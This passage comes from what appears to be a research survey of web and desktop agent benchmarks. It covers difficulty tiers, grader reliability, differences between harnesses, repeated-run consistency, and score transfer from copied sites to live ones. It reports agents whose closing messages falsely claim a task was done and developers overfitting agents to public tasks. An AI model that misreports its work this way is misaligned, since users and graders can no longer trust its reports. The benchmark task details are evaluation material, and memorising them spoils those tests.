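In that study, the fitted model rated the success as more likely in 93.7% of pairs with one success and one failure. The tier labels ordered 73% of such pairs correctly for Claude Computer Use 3.7. The comparison favors the fitted model, because it was fitted to those same results and could also use differences between agents. Still, a label based on the steps a person takes probably misses much of what makes a task hard for agents.

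Human effort predicts fitted difficulty in some settings. *Agent psychometrics* (2026), a study of coding agents, cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Each doubling of that time then divides the odds of success by the same factor. Under the step-by-step formula, each doubling of task length instead squares the probability of success.

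The two rules can agree on short tasks and diverge on long ones. If an agent completes 50% of 10-minute tasks and 25% of 20-minute tasks, the step-by-step formula predicts that it will complete 0.5^8, or 0.4%, of 80-minute tasks. Under the other rule, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by three, so the odds fall from 1 at 10 minutes to 1/27 at 80 minutes. That gives a success rate of 3.6%, about nine times as high. Scores on short tasks are therefore a poor basis for forecasting scores on long ones unless the forecaster knows which rule applies.

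Some of the data for a similar study of web agents already exist. The OSU NLP Group, which runs the Online-Mind2Web leaderboard, publishes human verdicts task by task. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OSWorld* dataset has results for 67 agents on the 369 short desktop tasks in the benchmark of the same name.

The six agents from 2025 would be too few to rank the 300 tasks finely by difficulty. In the Rasch model, when every agent attempts every task once, a task's estimated difficulty depends only on how many agents completed it, so six agents could sort the tasks into at most seven groups.

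### Easy for people, hard for agents

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026) compares human and agent difficulty directly. Its 108 long tasks combine desktop programs with 31 self-hosted websites, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim, for example, the agent has to collect receipts from an email account, match them with bank charges, find personal details in an old report and react to an email that arrives while it is working.

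XLANG Lab called a task easy for people if it took under 30 minutes, medium if it took up to two hours, and hard if it took longer. It rated difficulty for agents by averaging five models' partial scores, the share of a task's checkpoints that each model passed. A task was easy for agents if that average was above 70% and hard if it was below 30%.

For long tasks, difficulty for people broadly matches difficulty for agents. Of the tasks that were hard for people, 76.3% were also hard for agents, compared with 57.4% of the medium ones. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed any task that takes more than 163 minutes.

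For short tasks, the time people needed was a poor predictor of difficulty for agents. Only 11.1% of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for agents, while 44.4% were hard for agents. These shares equal one-ninth and four-ninths, so the group may contain as few as nine tasks. The cutoffs are also arbitrary, as XLANG Lab acknowledges. With stronger models, tasks would move out of the hard group even if the tasks stayed the same.

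The individual cases are more convincing than the percentages. On a hotel-booking site, a promotional pop-up drifts across the page. A person closes it without thinking. An agent locates the close button in a screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks. In other tasks, a person can see at a glance whether an edited video looks right, while an agent has only a few still images. Neither problem increases the reference length. Sliders are a similar case.

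A difficulty estimate also depends partly on which agents were tested, because agents do well on different kinds of tasks. On tasks that need visual precision, GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 51.2% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.9%. On tasks where the agent should stop and ask the user something, Opus 4.7 led by 52.0% to 43.1%, though the benchmark has only six of these.

### Current scores on three web benchmarks

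Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* gives more recent Online-Mind2Web scores by tier. The company uses human reviewers to grade agents for the official leaderboard. The first row of the table shows the average scores of the six agents from 2025.

| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six agents from 2025, average | 65.9% | 34.3% | 18.9% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use (Google) | 77.1% | 71.3% | 55.4% | 69.0% |
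| Navigator n1 (Yutori) | 90.1% | 76.2% | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Navigator n1.5 (Yutori) | 100% | 96.5% | 96.1% | 97.3% |
| Handoff (Hark) | 100% | 95.0% | 100% | 97.7% |

The gap between easy and hard tasks shrinks from 47 points in the first row to 4 for Navigator n1.5, and it disappears for Handoff. Handoff failed seven tasks, all medium. Navigator n1.5 failed eight, five medium and three hard. With so few failures, one website outage can change a tier's score by more than a point, and we can no longer learn anything useful about these agents from the labels.

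In *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (2026), Yutori describes its result as essentially "solving" the benchmark. Several other developers report scores above 90%, including 92.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Browser Use, which makes the harness of the same name, reports 97%, and Blink reports 100% in every tier. Yutori measured 90.2% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. These figures come from more than one kind of grader, so their order means little.

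Browser Use attributes its few failures to unavailable sites, ambiguous requests and sites that have changed since the benchmark was created. A tier based on reference length can't predict any of these. An agent may complete a 20-step task on a working site but will fail an easy one if the site is offline.

Whatever its faults, the step-by-step formula illustrates why the tiers no longer separate the best agents. An agent that gets 99.5% of steps right would complete 98% of 4-step tasks, 96% of 8-step tasks and 93% of 14-step tasks. These differences are too small to measure reliably with 300 tasks. The same agent would complete 61% of 100-step tasks and 22% of 300-step tasks. The hard tier's 11-step threshold is low by the standards of newer benchmarks.

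Some of the improvement may be specific to these tasks, which are public. The OSU NLP Group asks developers not to train agents on them. Browser Use improved its agent with an automated research loop and says such loops naturally overfit, finding fixes that work only on the tasks used in the loop. It rejected such fixes and checked the agent on tasks the loop hadn't seen. Several independent developers have achieved high scores, so overfitting is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

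The other two established web benchmarks are in different states. In November 2026, Steel.dev listed these leaders, without a breakdown by difficulty:

| Benchmark | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | browser-control with Claude Fable 5, 99.19% | Alumnium, 98.5% | Surfer 2, 97.1% |
| WebArena | WebTactix with DeepSeek v3.2, 74.3% | OpAgent, 71.6% | ColorBrowserAgent, 71.2% |

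WebVoyager can no longer separate strong agents, and it was never very demanding. Xue and colleagues' simple Google-search agent solved 51% of the 100 tasks they tried it on. The leading score of 99.19% can't come from a single run on all 643 tasks, because no whole number of successes out of 643 gives that percentage. The developer may have averaged several runs or left some tasks out. According to Browser Use, many companies remove tasks they consider impossible before they report a score.

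WebArena appears to have more room for improvement, since its best score is still below the human score of 78.24%. The margin of error is about 3 points, so the top three entries are close to tied. WebArena's lower top score doesn't necessarily mean that it is harder for current models, because the leading entry runs on DeepSeek v3.2, which is far from the strongest model available, and faults in the automatic grading may hold scores down.

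Agents still scored differently on newer tasks on live websites in mid-2026. *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* reports Browser Use's tests of models on 100 tasks that include downloaded files, PDFs and information spread over several sites. Claude Fable 5 completed 80%, 12 points more than the next model, GPT-5.5. The Fable 5 run cost $580.87, or nearly $6 per task.

### How quickly OSWorld 2.0 became easier

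OSWorld's history suggests that even much harder tasks may not separate agents for long. Its original tasks take a person about two minutes, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed the best system at 90.2% on a checked version of them in August. OSWorld 2.0, which appeared in June 2026, has tasks about 48 times as long. The best agent at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of them.

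Tasks have 27 checkpoints on average, and an agent must pass all of a task's checkpoints to complete it in full. Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8%. If it had passed each checkpoint independently with that probability, it would have fully completed fewer than one task in a million. It completed more than that, so its failures must have been concentrated in certain tasks, which is further evidence against treating errors as independent.

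The table shows how both scores have changed. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* reports the results for Claude Opus 5 (Snorkel AI helped develop the benchmark). Steel.dev lists Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI reported the score for GPT-6 Astra, and the last row comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Model | Version of the test | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
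| GPT-5.5 | June release | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June release | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower result | Snorkel AI's leaderboard | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher result | Snorkel AI's leaderboard | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August release, with modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | August release, offline tasks only | Not reported | 72.6% |
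| Claude Fable 5.2 | OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks only | Not reported | 89.3% |

By the strictest measure, the best score roughly doubled in less than six months, but the best agent still leaves more than half of the tasks unfinished. The 20.6% in the second row counts only fully completed tasks, while the 89.3% in the last row includes partial credit, so the two figures don't show that agents more than quadrupled their score.

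Part of the rise also comes from changes to the test. The August release altered both tasks and grading, and OSWorld 2.1 revised the test again. Fable 5.1 has a partial score of 77.9% on the modified August version and 83.5% on the offline tasks of version 2.1, while GPT-6 Astra has 72.6% and 79.5%. Changing the test therefore added about 6 or 7 points without any change in the model. The two results for Opus 5 differ by 13 points in full completion at the same level of effort, and different releases may also explain this gap.

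The step limit also affects scores, as it did on Odysseys. In Snorkel AI's results, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 4.6% of the tasks with 150 steps, 13.0% with 300 and 13.9% with 500, while GPT-5.5 completed 13% at all three limits. GPT-5.5 therefore completed nearly three times as many tasks as Opus 4.7 with 150 steps, but about as many with 500. GPT-5.5 could perform several actions per step, while Opus 4.7 performed one at a time in these runs, so the lower limits gave Opus 4.7 much less opportunity to act.

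## How much does a score depend on the grader and the agent software?

Revisions to OSWorld 2.0 raised scores by 6 or 7 points without any change in the model. A different grader can move a score much further. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) regraded attempts that GPT-5 had already made. On WebVoyager, the benchmark's own judge passed 90.6% of them and a new judge passed 71.0%. On Online-Mind2Web, the score fell from 62.0% to 48.6%. Changing the agent software can shift scores by a similar amount, so a success rate depends on the model, the agent software and the grader.

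### Three kinds of grader

A fixed rule is a program that checks for a specified result, such as WebArena's check of the newest forum post. It takes little compute and gives the same verdict every time, but someone has to write one for each task and foresee every acceptable outcome. Human graders can recognize an unexpected solution, but they are slow, and they had to review 1,800 attempts for the six agents on Online-Mind2Web. An AI judge is faster than people and more flexible than a rule, but it can misread a screenshot or accept a false statement as true.

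Xue and colleagues built a judge called WebJudge for Online-Mind2Web. One task is to browse used Mercedes-Benz cars from model years 2004 to 2012 on the car-pricing site KBB and sort them by highest price. WebJudge grades an attempt in three stages:

1. It lists the requirements stated in the task, such as the make, the years and the sort order.
2. It describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps those rated 3 or higher.
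3. It decides between success and failure, using the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions.

Operator set the years to 2001–2012, so its attempt failed. The second stage matters because a judge given only the last screenshot can miss a filter set earlier, but Operator's attempts often produce more than 100 screenshots, too many for a judge to examine at once.

WebJudge, using OpenAI's o4-mini as its model, agreed with human graders on 85.7% of attempts, and its success rates differed from theirs by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The agreement may be slightly inflated because the judge's instructions include the 2001–2012 mistake as an example of a failure.

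The small average gap is also what remains after larger errors partly cancel out. People passed 184 of Operator's 300 attempts and WebJudge passed 175, but they disagreed on 49, so WebJudge must have passed 20 attempts that people failed and failed 29 that people passed. For Claude Computer Use 3.7, the same calculation gives 13 and 40. WebJudge lowered Claude's score more than Operator's, so Operator's lead grew from 5 points under human grading to 11 under WebJudge.

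Some verdicts depend on how the judge's instructions define success, which may differ from how a user would define it. Under WebJudge's rules, an agent that types all the requirements into a search box can fail even if the results happen to match, while a correctly filtered search that finds nothing passes.

### Why a judge shouldn't trust the closing message

Many agents end with a message to the user, and the message can be wrong. In one Online-Mind2Web task, the agent had to find the most recent health and safety jobs that met certain conditions. Browser Use said it had found the most recent ones, but it had never sorted the list by date. A judge looks for signs that each requirement was met, and a message like this provides them. To catch the error, the judge has to notice that the agent never used the sort menu.

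WebVoyager's original judge receives the agent's closing message and the screenshots, but not the list of actions. When it ran on o4-mini, it agreed with people 78.7% of the time, 7 percentage points less than WebJudge on the same model. Xue and colleagues found that false closing messages often led it to mark failed attempts as successful.

WebJudge ignores the agent's closing message, so false claims in it can't affect the score. But on a read task, that message is what the user receives. An agent could open the right page, report the wrong opening hours and still pass.

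### Errors in both directions

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) tested graders in *AgentRewardBench*. They collected 1,302 attempts by agents running on four models, across five benchmarks, and experts labeled each attempt a success or a failure. They compared these labels with the verdicts of 12 judges and of the benchmarks' official rules. A grader's precision is the share of its passes that were real successes, and its recall is the share of real successes that it passed.

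None of the judges reached 70% precision, so more than three in ten of their passes were wrong. In one case, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge counted it as a purchase.

The official rules had higher precision, 83.8%, but recall of only 55.9%. One WebArena question asks which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule accepts only the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejects a full sentence that contains it.

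The table shows how the three kinds of grader scored the same attempts on a sample of WebArena tasks.

| Model | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Official rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge scored every agent too high and the rules scored every agent too low, but by very different amounts. The rules scored Claude 24 points too low and Qwen2.5-VL only 4 points too low, so adding a fixed number would not correct the scores. The rules also ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts ranked it below. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 78 tasks, in which case Qwen2.5-VL's lead under the rules would be just three tasks.

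Later judges are more precise. On the same attempts, WebJudge with o4-mini reached 82.0% precision, but its 47.8% recall was even lower than the rule-based grader's.

Rules work better when they check what changed in the software instead of the wording of an answer. On WorkArena, where a program looks up the new database entry, the official rules had 100% precision and 91.9% recall. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared programs that read the state of the application with a judge on 120 desktop tasks. The programs matched human verdicts on 113 tasks, and the judge matched on 95.

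Such checks can still be too narrow. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports an audit of OSWorld-Verified, the checked version of the short desktop tasks. The scripts passed no failed attempts, but they rejected about 35 valid ones. For example, one agent saved a picture as "Mount Huashan.jpg", which wasn't among the file names the script allowed.

### When people disagree

Human verdicts aren't a perfect standard either, partly because "success" can mean different things. Rosset and colleagues' judge gives a process score for how well the agent worked and a separate outcome result for whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that finds the right product but is stopped by a login page can earn full credit for process and still fail on outcome. On Online-Mind2Web, GPT-5 scored 64.9% for process and 48.6% for outcome.

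The new judge was stricter than the WebVoyager judge and WebJudge when Rosset and colleagues compared all three with human graders on 106 Online-Mind2Web attempts by Fara-7B, a small agent. It passed 8% of the attempts that the human graders marked as failures, while WebJudge passed 40% and the WebVoyager judge passed 60%. But it also failed 31% of the attempts that the human graders marked as successes, compared with 12% for each of the others. GPT-5's lower scores under the new judge may therefore be somewhat too low.

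The human graders agreed with each other only moderately (kappa 0.53 to 0.57). After reading the new judge's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. They had probably overlooked some mistakes, although some graders may have deferred to the judge.

### Clearer tasks and fixed procedures

Graders have less to disagree about when the task is clear. *Emergence WebVoyager*, published in March 2026, revises the original benchmark and has 535 tasks. It changes the wording in four main ways:

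- Each task names the website the agent must use. In the original, an agent that got stuck could switch to another site or a search engine.
- Some original tasks asked the agent to "book" a hotel when the authors only wanted it to find one. The new wording is "find".
- More than 75 original tasks contained fixed dates that have since passed. Testers moved them forward by different amounts, which changes how many months an agent must click through in a calendar. The new dates are always a set number of days ahead.
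- A request for locksmiths "open now" became one for locksmiths open at 10 a.m., so the answer no longer depends on when the test runs.

The revision also drops questions that a model could answer from memory, such as the men's 100-meter world record.

The testing procedure is fixed too. Testers should use a US internet address, because sites such as ESPN look different in other countries. A person may step in when a CAPTCHA appears. Testers may repeat an attempt after a website outage, but not after a mistake by the agent or a bug in its software. Each task has written criteria for success, and two researchers review it independently. Their verdicts agreed 95.9% of the time.

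Operator completed 68.6% of the revised tasks, ranging from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's website. OpenAI had reported 87% on the original benchmark. Some of the new tasks are harder, and OpenAI had left out an unknown number of the old ones, so the 18-point difference doesn't measure how much OpenAI's figure was inflated. Emergence AI, which revised the benchmark, also develops a competing agent, Agent-E.

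### The same model in two harnesses

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tests the same models on Online-Mind2Web in two harnesses, SeeAct and Browser Use. The table combines figures from the *Online Mind2Web* and *Browser-Use* pages of the leaderboard, which Princeton University hosts. Each figure comes from a single run on 300 tasks, and all the models date from 2025.

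| Model | SeeAct | Browser Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 32.0% |
| o3 | 39.0% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| o4-mini, high effort | 32.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.3% | 36.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.7% | 29.0% |

GPT-5 beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 14 points in SeeAct and lost to it by 6 in Browser Use, so which model scored higher depended on the agent software. Kapoor and colleagues observe that Claude models do better in Browser Use and OpenAI's models in SeeAct, but GPT-4.1 is an exception. The smaller differences, such as those for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini, could be due to chance.

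Costs varied even more than scores. The GPT-5 run in SeeAct cost $171, while the Claude Sonnet 4 run in Browser Use cost $1,577 and scored 2 points lower. The leaderboard now carries a warning that some of its listed costs are double the true amount. Even if only the Claude figure is doubled, that run cost more than four times as much as the GPT-5 run.

Harnesses also differ in how many steps they allow. In Xue and colleagues' comparison of six agents, the limit was 25 steps for SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E, and 50 for Claude Computer Use 3.7. The extra steps may account for part of Claude's large lead over those three.

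A harness can also give the model instructions that conflict with the benchmark's. The instructions for AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, require agents to return a blank answer if they can't find the information. Kapoor and colleagues found that the harness's instructions required an answer in every case, along with a marker for failure. Some models therefore lost points for writing an explanation where the correct response was a blank.

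Developers often add modules to a harness, such as a memory of how earlier tasks went. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) tested three such modules on 655 WebArena tasks with Gemini 3 Flash. Agents with a module and a 10-step limit completed between 39.3% and 41.0% of the tasks. A plain agent with a 15-step limit completed 44.8% and processed less text in total. Adding a module may therefore improve a score less than allowing a few more steps.

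### Succeeding every time

A user who hands over a weekly errand needs the agent to succeed every week. If an agent has an 80% chance of succeeding on each independent try, its chance of doing so five times in a row is 0.8^5, or about 33%.

A published score of 80% doesn't imply that figure, though, because it is an average over different tasks. If p_i is the agent's chance of completing task i, the share of tasks it can be expected to complete k times in a row is the average of

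p_i^k.

Suppose two agents each have an 80% success rate on a benchmark of ten tasks. One has an 80% chance of completing any task on each attempt, so it would be expected to complete 33% of the tasks five times in a row. The other always completes the same eight tasks and never completes the remaining two, so it would complete 80% of the tasks five times in a row.

Hajimiri and colleagues measured where real web agents fall between these extremes. They ran each agent three times on WebArena's 187 shopping tasks. These are the results for the plain agent:

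| Model | Average success | Completed every time | Completed once or twice | Never completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.8% | 79 tasks | 22 tasks | 86 tasks |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.5% | 52 tasks | 35 tasks | 100 tasks |

Gemini 3 Flash completed 42.3% of the tasks in all three runs. Cubing its average score would have predicted 11%. Most of its failures were on tasks it never completed, so a user could learn which tasks not to give it. GPT-5.4 mini was less predictable, with mixed results on 40% of the tasks it completed at least once.

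Three runs often miss occasional failures. An agent with a 90% chance of completing a task will succeed three times in a row 73% of the time, but ten times in a row only 35% of the time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent based on GPT-5, run ten times on OSWorld's short desktop tasks, completed about 78% of them at least once but only about 36% all ten times.

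Some of this inconsistency comes from vague instructions. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the tasks to state what the grading program would check, the share that GPT-5 completed in all three attempts rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. The agent had sometimes chosen a reasonable interpretation that the grader didn't accept.

An agent's overall score can stay the same between runs while its results on individual tasks change. Guan and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini twice on 278 of their single-component tasks, using only screenshots. It scored 52.5% both times, but the result changed on 17.3% of the tasks. A single success is even weaker evidence of reliability than a stable score. In *ReUseIt* (2025), a web agent succeeded at least once on each of six everyday tasks, such as searching for flights, but its average success rate over repeated runs was 27.9%.

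Real errands also vary in their details. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) measures whether an agent can handle every tested version of a ServiceNow task when the records and values change. A browser agent running on GPT-5.4 did so for 15.2% of task types. An agent that ran on the same model but typed commands instead of using a browser did so for 45.5%, although the two interfaces had similar average success rates. With two Claude models, the browser agent was more consistent.

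### What a published score must state

Past results on WebVoyager show how much can be missing. *Emergence WebVoyager* compares how developers obtained their scores, including these:

| Agent | Tasks used | Grading | Blocked by a CAPTCHA | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | All 643 | One person per task | Counted as a failure | 73.2% |
| Browser Use | 588 | Software, with people rechecking failures | Not stated | 89% |
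| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | Software | Not stated | 85.8% |
| Project Mariner (Google) | Unknown number removed | Three people per task | Not stated | 83.5% |
| Operator | Unknown number removed | Not stated | Not stated | 87% |

Rechecking only the failures can raise a score by several points. If people had rechecked only the Operator attempts that WebJudge marked as failures on Online-Mind2Web, they would have restored the 29 real successes but left the 20 wrong passes in place. The score would have been 68% instead of 61%.

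Before anyone can compare two scores, both reports need to state:

- the exact model and the date of the run, since Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers change a model without changing its name
- the harness, what it shows the model, and its limits on steps and spending
- the version of the benchmark and every task that the testers removed or reworded (Skyvern's developers changed a search for a five-star recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars)
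- who or what graded the attempts, how often that grader disagrees with people, and which verdicts someone rechecked
- the number of runs, the rule for retries, and whether the score is an average or the best result
- the country where the agent ran and how the testers treated CAPTCHAs and outages

*Emergence WebVoyager* also asks developers to publish completion times and a recording of every attempt. An outsider can use the recordings to grade two agents the same way, even if their developers used different graders.

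## Do scores carry over from one test to another, and from copied sites to live ones?

In early 2025, Browser Use and Operator both had published success rates near 90% on WebVoyager. Xue and colleagues then ran the two agents on Online-Mind2Web, which also uses live sites. Human graders passed 30.0% of Browser Use's attempts and 61.3% of Operator's. The WebVoyager scores did not predict these much lower results or the large gap between the two agents.

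Expecting 90% again assumes level transfer, where an agent scores about the same in a second setting. Expecting a tie assumes rank transfer, where agents keep their order. Rank transfer is enough for choosing between two agents, but deciding whether to trust an agent with a job at all requires level transfer. Developers also want to know whether a gain on one test brings a gain on another, since an agent can improve by learning habits that help with only one set of tasks.

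Researchers often measure rank transfer with Spearman's correlation. If n agents have a rank on both tests, and d is the difference between an agent's two ranks, then (without ties)

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The rank correlation is 1 if both tests rank the agents in the same order and −1 if the second reverses it. A 1 is weak evidence when there are few agents, because the orders can match by chance. If the second test ranked them at random, three agents would keep their original order one time in 6, and four agents one time in 24.

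### Two tests on live sites

Three of the agents that Xue and colleagues tested also had WebVoyager scores from their developers:

| Agent | WebVoyager, developer's score | Online-Mind2Web, human graders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 89% | 30.0% | 59 points |
| Operator | 87% | 61.3% | 26 points |
| Agent-E | 73.2% | 28.0% | 45 points |

None of the agents' scores carried over, and their ranking changed too. Browser Use went from slightly ahead of Operator to 31 points behind it, which put it about level with Agent-E.

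Xue and colleagues blame the WebVoyager tasks for much of this. The benchmark covers only 15 sites, and a language model wrote many of its tasks as variations on older ones. They used their simple Google-search agent, which never sets a filter or fills in a form, to find out how many tasks require operating a website.

This agent solved 51% of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a similar sample from Online-Mind2Web, where most of the tasks it solved were in the easy tier. The 29-point difference has a margin of error of about 13 points, so WebVoyager clearly has a larger share of tasks with a shortcut.

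Shortcuts alone can't explain the drop in scores, though. If Browser Use completed every WebVoyager task that had a shortcut (51% of them), it must also have completed about 78% of the rest to score 89%. At the same two rates, it would have scored about 82% on Online-Mind2Web, where 22% of tasks have a shortcut. By this estimate, the smaller share of tasks with shortcuts accounts for 6 or 7 of the 59 points Browser Use lost, and about 8 of the 26 Operator lost.

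The remaining Online-Mind2Web tasks are probably harder as well, and Xue and colleagues told the agents not to use Google Search. The graders also differed. Browser Use's developers had relied on WebVoyager's own judge, and GPT-5's score on that benchmark later fell by about 20 points when a stricter judge regraded the same attempts. The old scores predicted the new ones poorly, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap came from each cause.

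A larger set of scores gives a similar result. *WebHarbor* lists 14 agents with results on both WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web. They averaged 73.5% on WebVoyager and 45.4% on Online-Mind2Web, but the gap ranged from 7 points for one agent to 44 for another. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks is about 0.47. With 14 agents, unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least that far from zero nearly one time in ten. The scores come from more than one research group, which may have weakened the correlation.

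The leading agents now score almost as high on Online-Mind2Web as on WebVoyager. Browser Use reports 97% on Online-Mind2Web, and the best WebVoyager entry is above 99%. The scores are close because both tests have become too easy for these agents, so there is no reason to expect a similar score on a harder test.

### Tedious chores on copies and on live sites

In *WebChoreArena*, Miyai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) directly compared self-hosted copies with live sites. They wrote 532 chores for four of WebArena's copied websites. One chore is to add up the comments on a forum's top 40 posts, and another is to count how many of a user's latest 600 submissions went to each forum. Eight students tried a sample of the chores and completed only about half, failing the rest because they miscounted or overlooked an instruction.

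The researchers then wrote 70 chores for real websites and ran three models on both sets:

| Model | 532 chores on copies | 70 chores on live sites | Live chores completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 5.7% | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% | 24.3% | 17 |
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 31.4% | 22 |

The three models rank in the same order on copied and live sites, though GPT-5 and Gemini scored about a third lower on live ones. GPT-4o is clearly last on both. The order of GPT-5 and Gemini is much less certain, because GPT-5 completed only five more live chores than Gemini, and the margin of error on that difference is about 15 points, twice the difference.

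The drop in scores is larger than chance would explain, but its cause is unclear. The live chores were different tasks and may have been harder. Miyai and colleagues also found that many websites blocked the agents and that content changed so often that answers were hard to check.

Scores can fail to carry over from one test to another even when both use the same copied websites. GPT-4o completed 42.8% of WebArena's original tasks but at most 6.8% of the chores. Trouble finding the right page explains only part of the gap. Depending on the website, GPT-4o reached the page it needed in 56% to 81% of the chores, but completed no more than 5.5% on any of the four sites. A test that mostly requires navigation would not have revealed GPT-4o's weakness at remembering and counting.

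Gains didn't carry over well either. In the same harness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 completed 23.1%, 36.8% and 48.3% of the chores, but scored nearly the same as one another on WebArena. Miyai and colleagues trace this partly to faults in WebArena. They examined 229 tasks that three models had failed and found 134 with a wrong answer key, ambiguous wording or unsuitable grading. In one, the user asks for the highest-rated product under $20. An agent bought a product with a 100% rating and failed, because the expected answer was that the site can't sort by rating. The 134 faulty tasks make up about 20% of all the tasks the researchers considered, so even a perfect agent would score about 80%.

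### The same sites, copied and live

*WebHarbor* allows a closer comparison because its contributors copied all 15 WebVoyager sites and built the copies to support that benchmark's tasks. They tested four agents on both versions:

| Agent | Live sites | Copies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% | 4.4 points |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4% | 76.4% | 10.0 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% | 18.8 points |
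| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% | 10.2 points |

All four agents ranked in the same order on live and copied sites, so the rank correlation is 1. All four also scored higher on the copies, which *WebHarbor* attributes to less trouble with changed content and restricted access. But no fixed correction would convert one set of scores into the other. Orchard-4B leads GPT-5.1 by 18 points on live sites and by only 4 on copies. Someone who saw only the copied results might reasonably treat the top three agents as equals.

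*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) recommends using the intraclass correlation to compare success rates with simulated and real users. In the version Caban uses, the value falls if one set of scores is consistently higher, even when both sets rank the agents in the same order. For these four agents, the value is about 0.44, below Caban's threshold of 0.70 for acceptable agreement. The figure is very rough with so few agents, but it illustrates how the same results can show perfect rank transfer and poor level transfer.

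### What a copy leaves out

*REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues) describes in detail how its imitations of 11 websites, including Airbnb, Amazon, Gmail and Uber, simplify the originals to make them testable. The benchmark has 112 tasks. In one, the agent must book two nights in December at the last place the user stayed in London and send the landlord a message that mentions the earlier visit.

Prices, availability and messages never change on these copies, and the date and time zone are fixed. The agent is already logged in, there are no CAPTCHAs, and no one pays for the stays it books. Each copy keeps its data in the browser, so a program can compare the data before and after an attempt to check exactly what the agent changed.

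Testers can switch some difficulties back on by changing the URL. On the copy of Uber, they can slow down the search for a driver, make it fail, or raise the price. They can't trigger such a failure on a live site, so the copies are better for finding out how an agent handles one particular problem, although they leave out many of the problems it will meet.

Some features of live sites are harder to copy. Yuan and colleagues point out that a real shop may have millions of products, while one of their machine-generated sites has tens or hundreds. These sites also can't reproduce flight availability that changes by the second, or a document that several people edit at once. *WebHarbor* replaces interactive maps and live price displays with fixed stand-ins. Copies can also be faulty. *WebHarbor*'s contributors inspected 26 early copies made by coding agents and found visual defects in 13, such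 as pictures that didn't match the product, and broken or shallow functions in 14, such as buttons that did nothing.

Agents ranked differently on REAL's copied sites than on the live sites in Online-Mind2Web. Anthropic's computer-use agent completed 42.9% of REAL's tasks and OpenAI's completed 7.1%, but OpenAI's Operator had beaten both Claude agents on Online-Mind2Web. The set-up may explain the reversal, since GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 14.3% in Garg and colleagues' own basic harness, twice as much as OpenAI's specialized agent. People given three minutes per task completed 96.4%, so the tasks weren't unreasonable. The harness changed along with the sites, so the reversal is weak evidence about the effect of using copied sites.

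### Putting the trouble back

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much ordinary web trouble hurts agents' performance by running the same tasks on clean and disturbed versions of a website. It covers 149 tasks on 10 artificial websites, with six kinds of disturbance and eight models. Its main measure is the share of checkpoints passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a required field. This isn't a success rate, because unfinished tasks also earn credit.

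The last column of the table is the rank correlation between the models' order on the clean sites and their order under each disturbance, calculated from the published scores.

| Disturbance | What happens on the site | Average checkpoints passed | Rank correlation with clean sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everything works | 54.3% | – |
| Messy page code | Hidden or decoy elements, text split into fragments | 49.8% | 0.98 |
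| Failed actions | A click or entry has a 35% chance of doing nothing | 46.1% | 0.93 |
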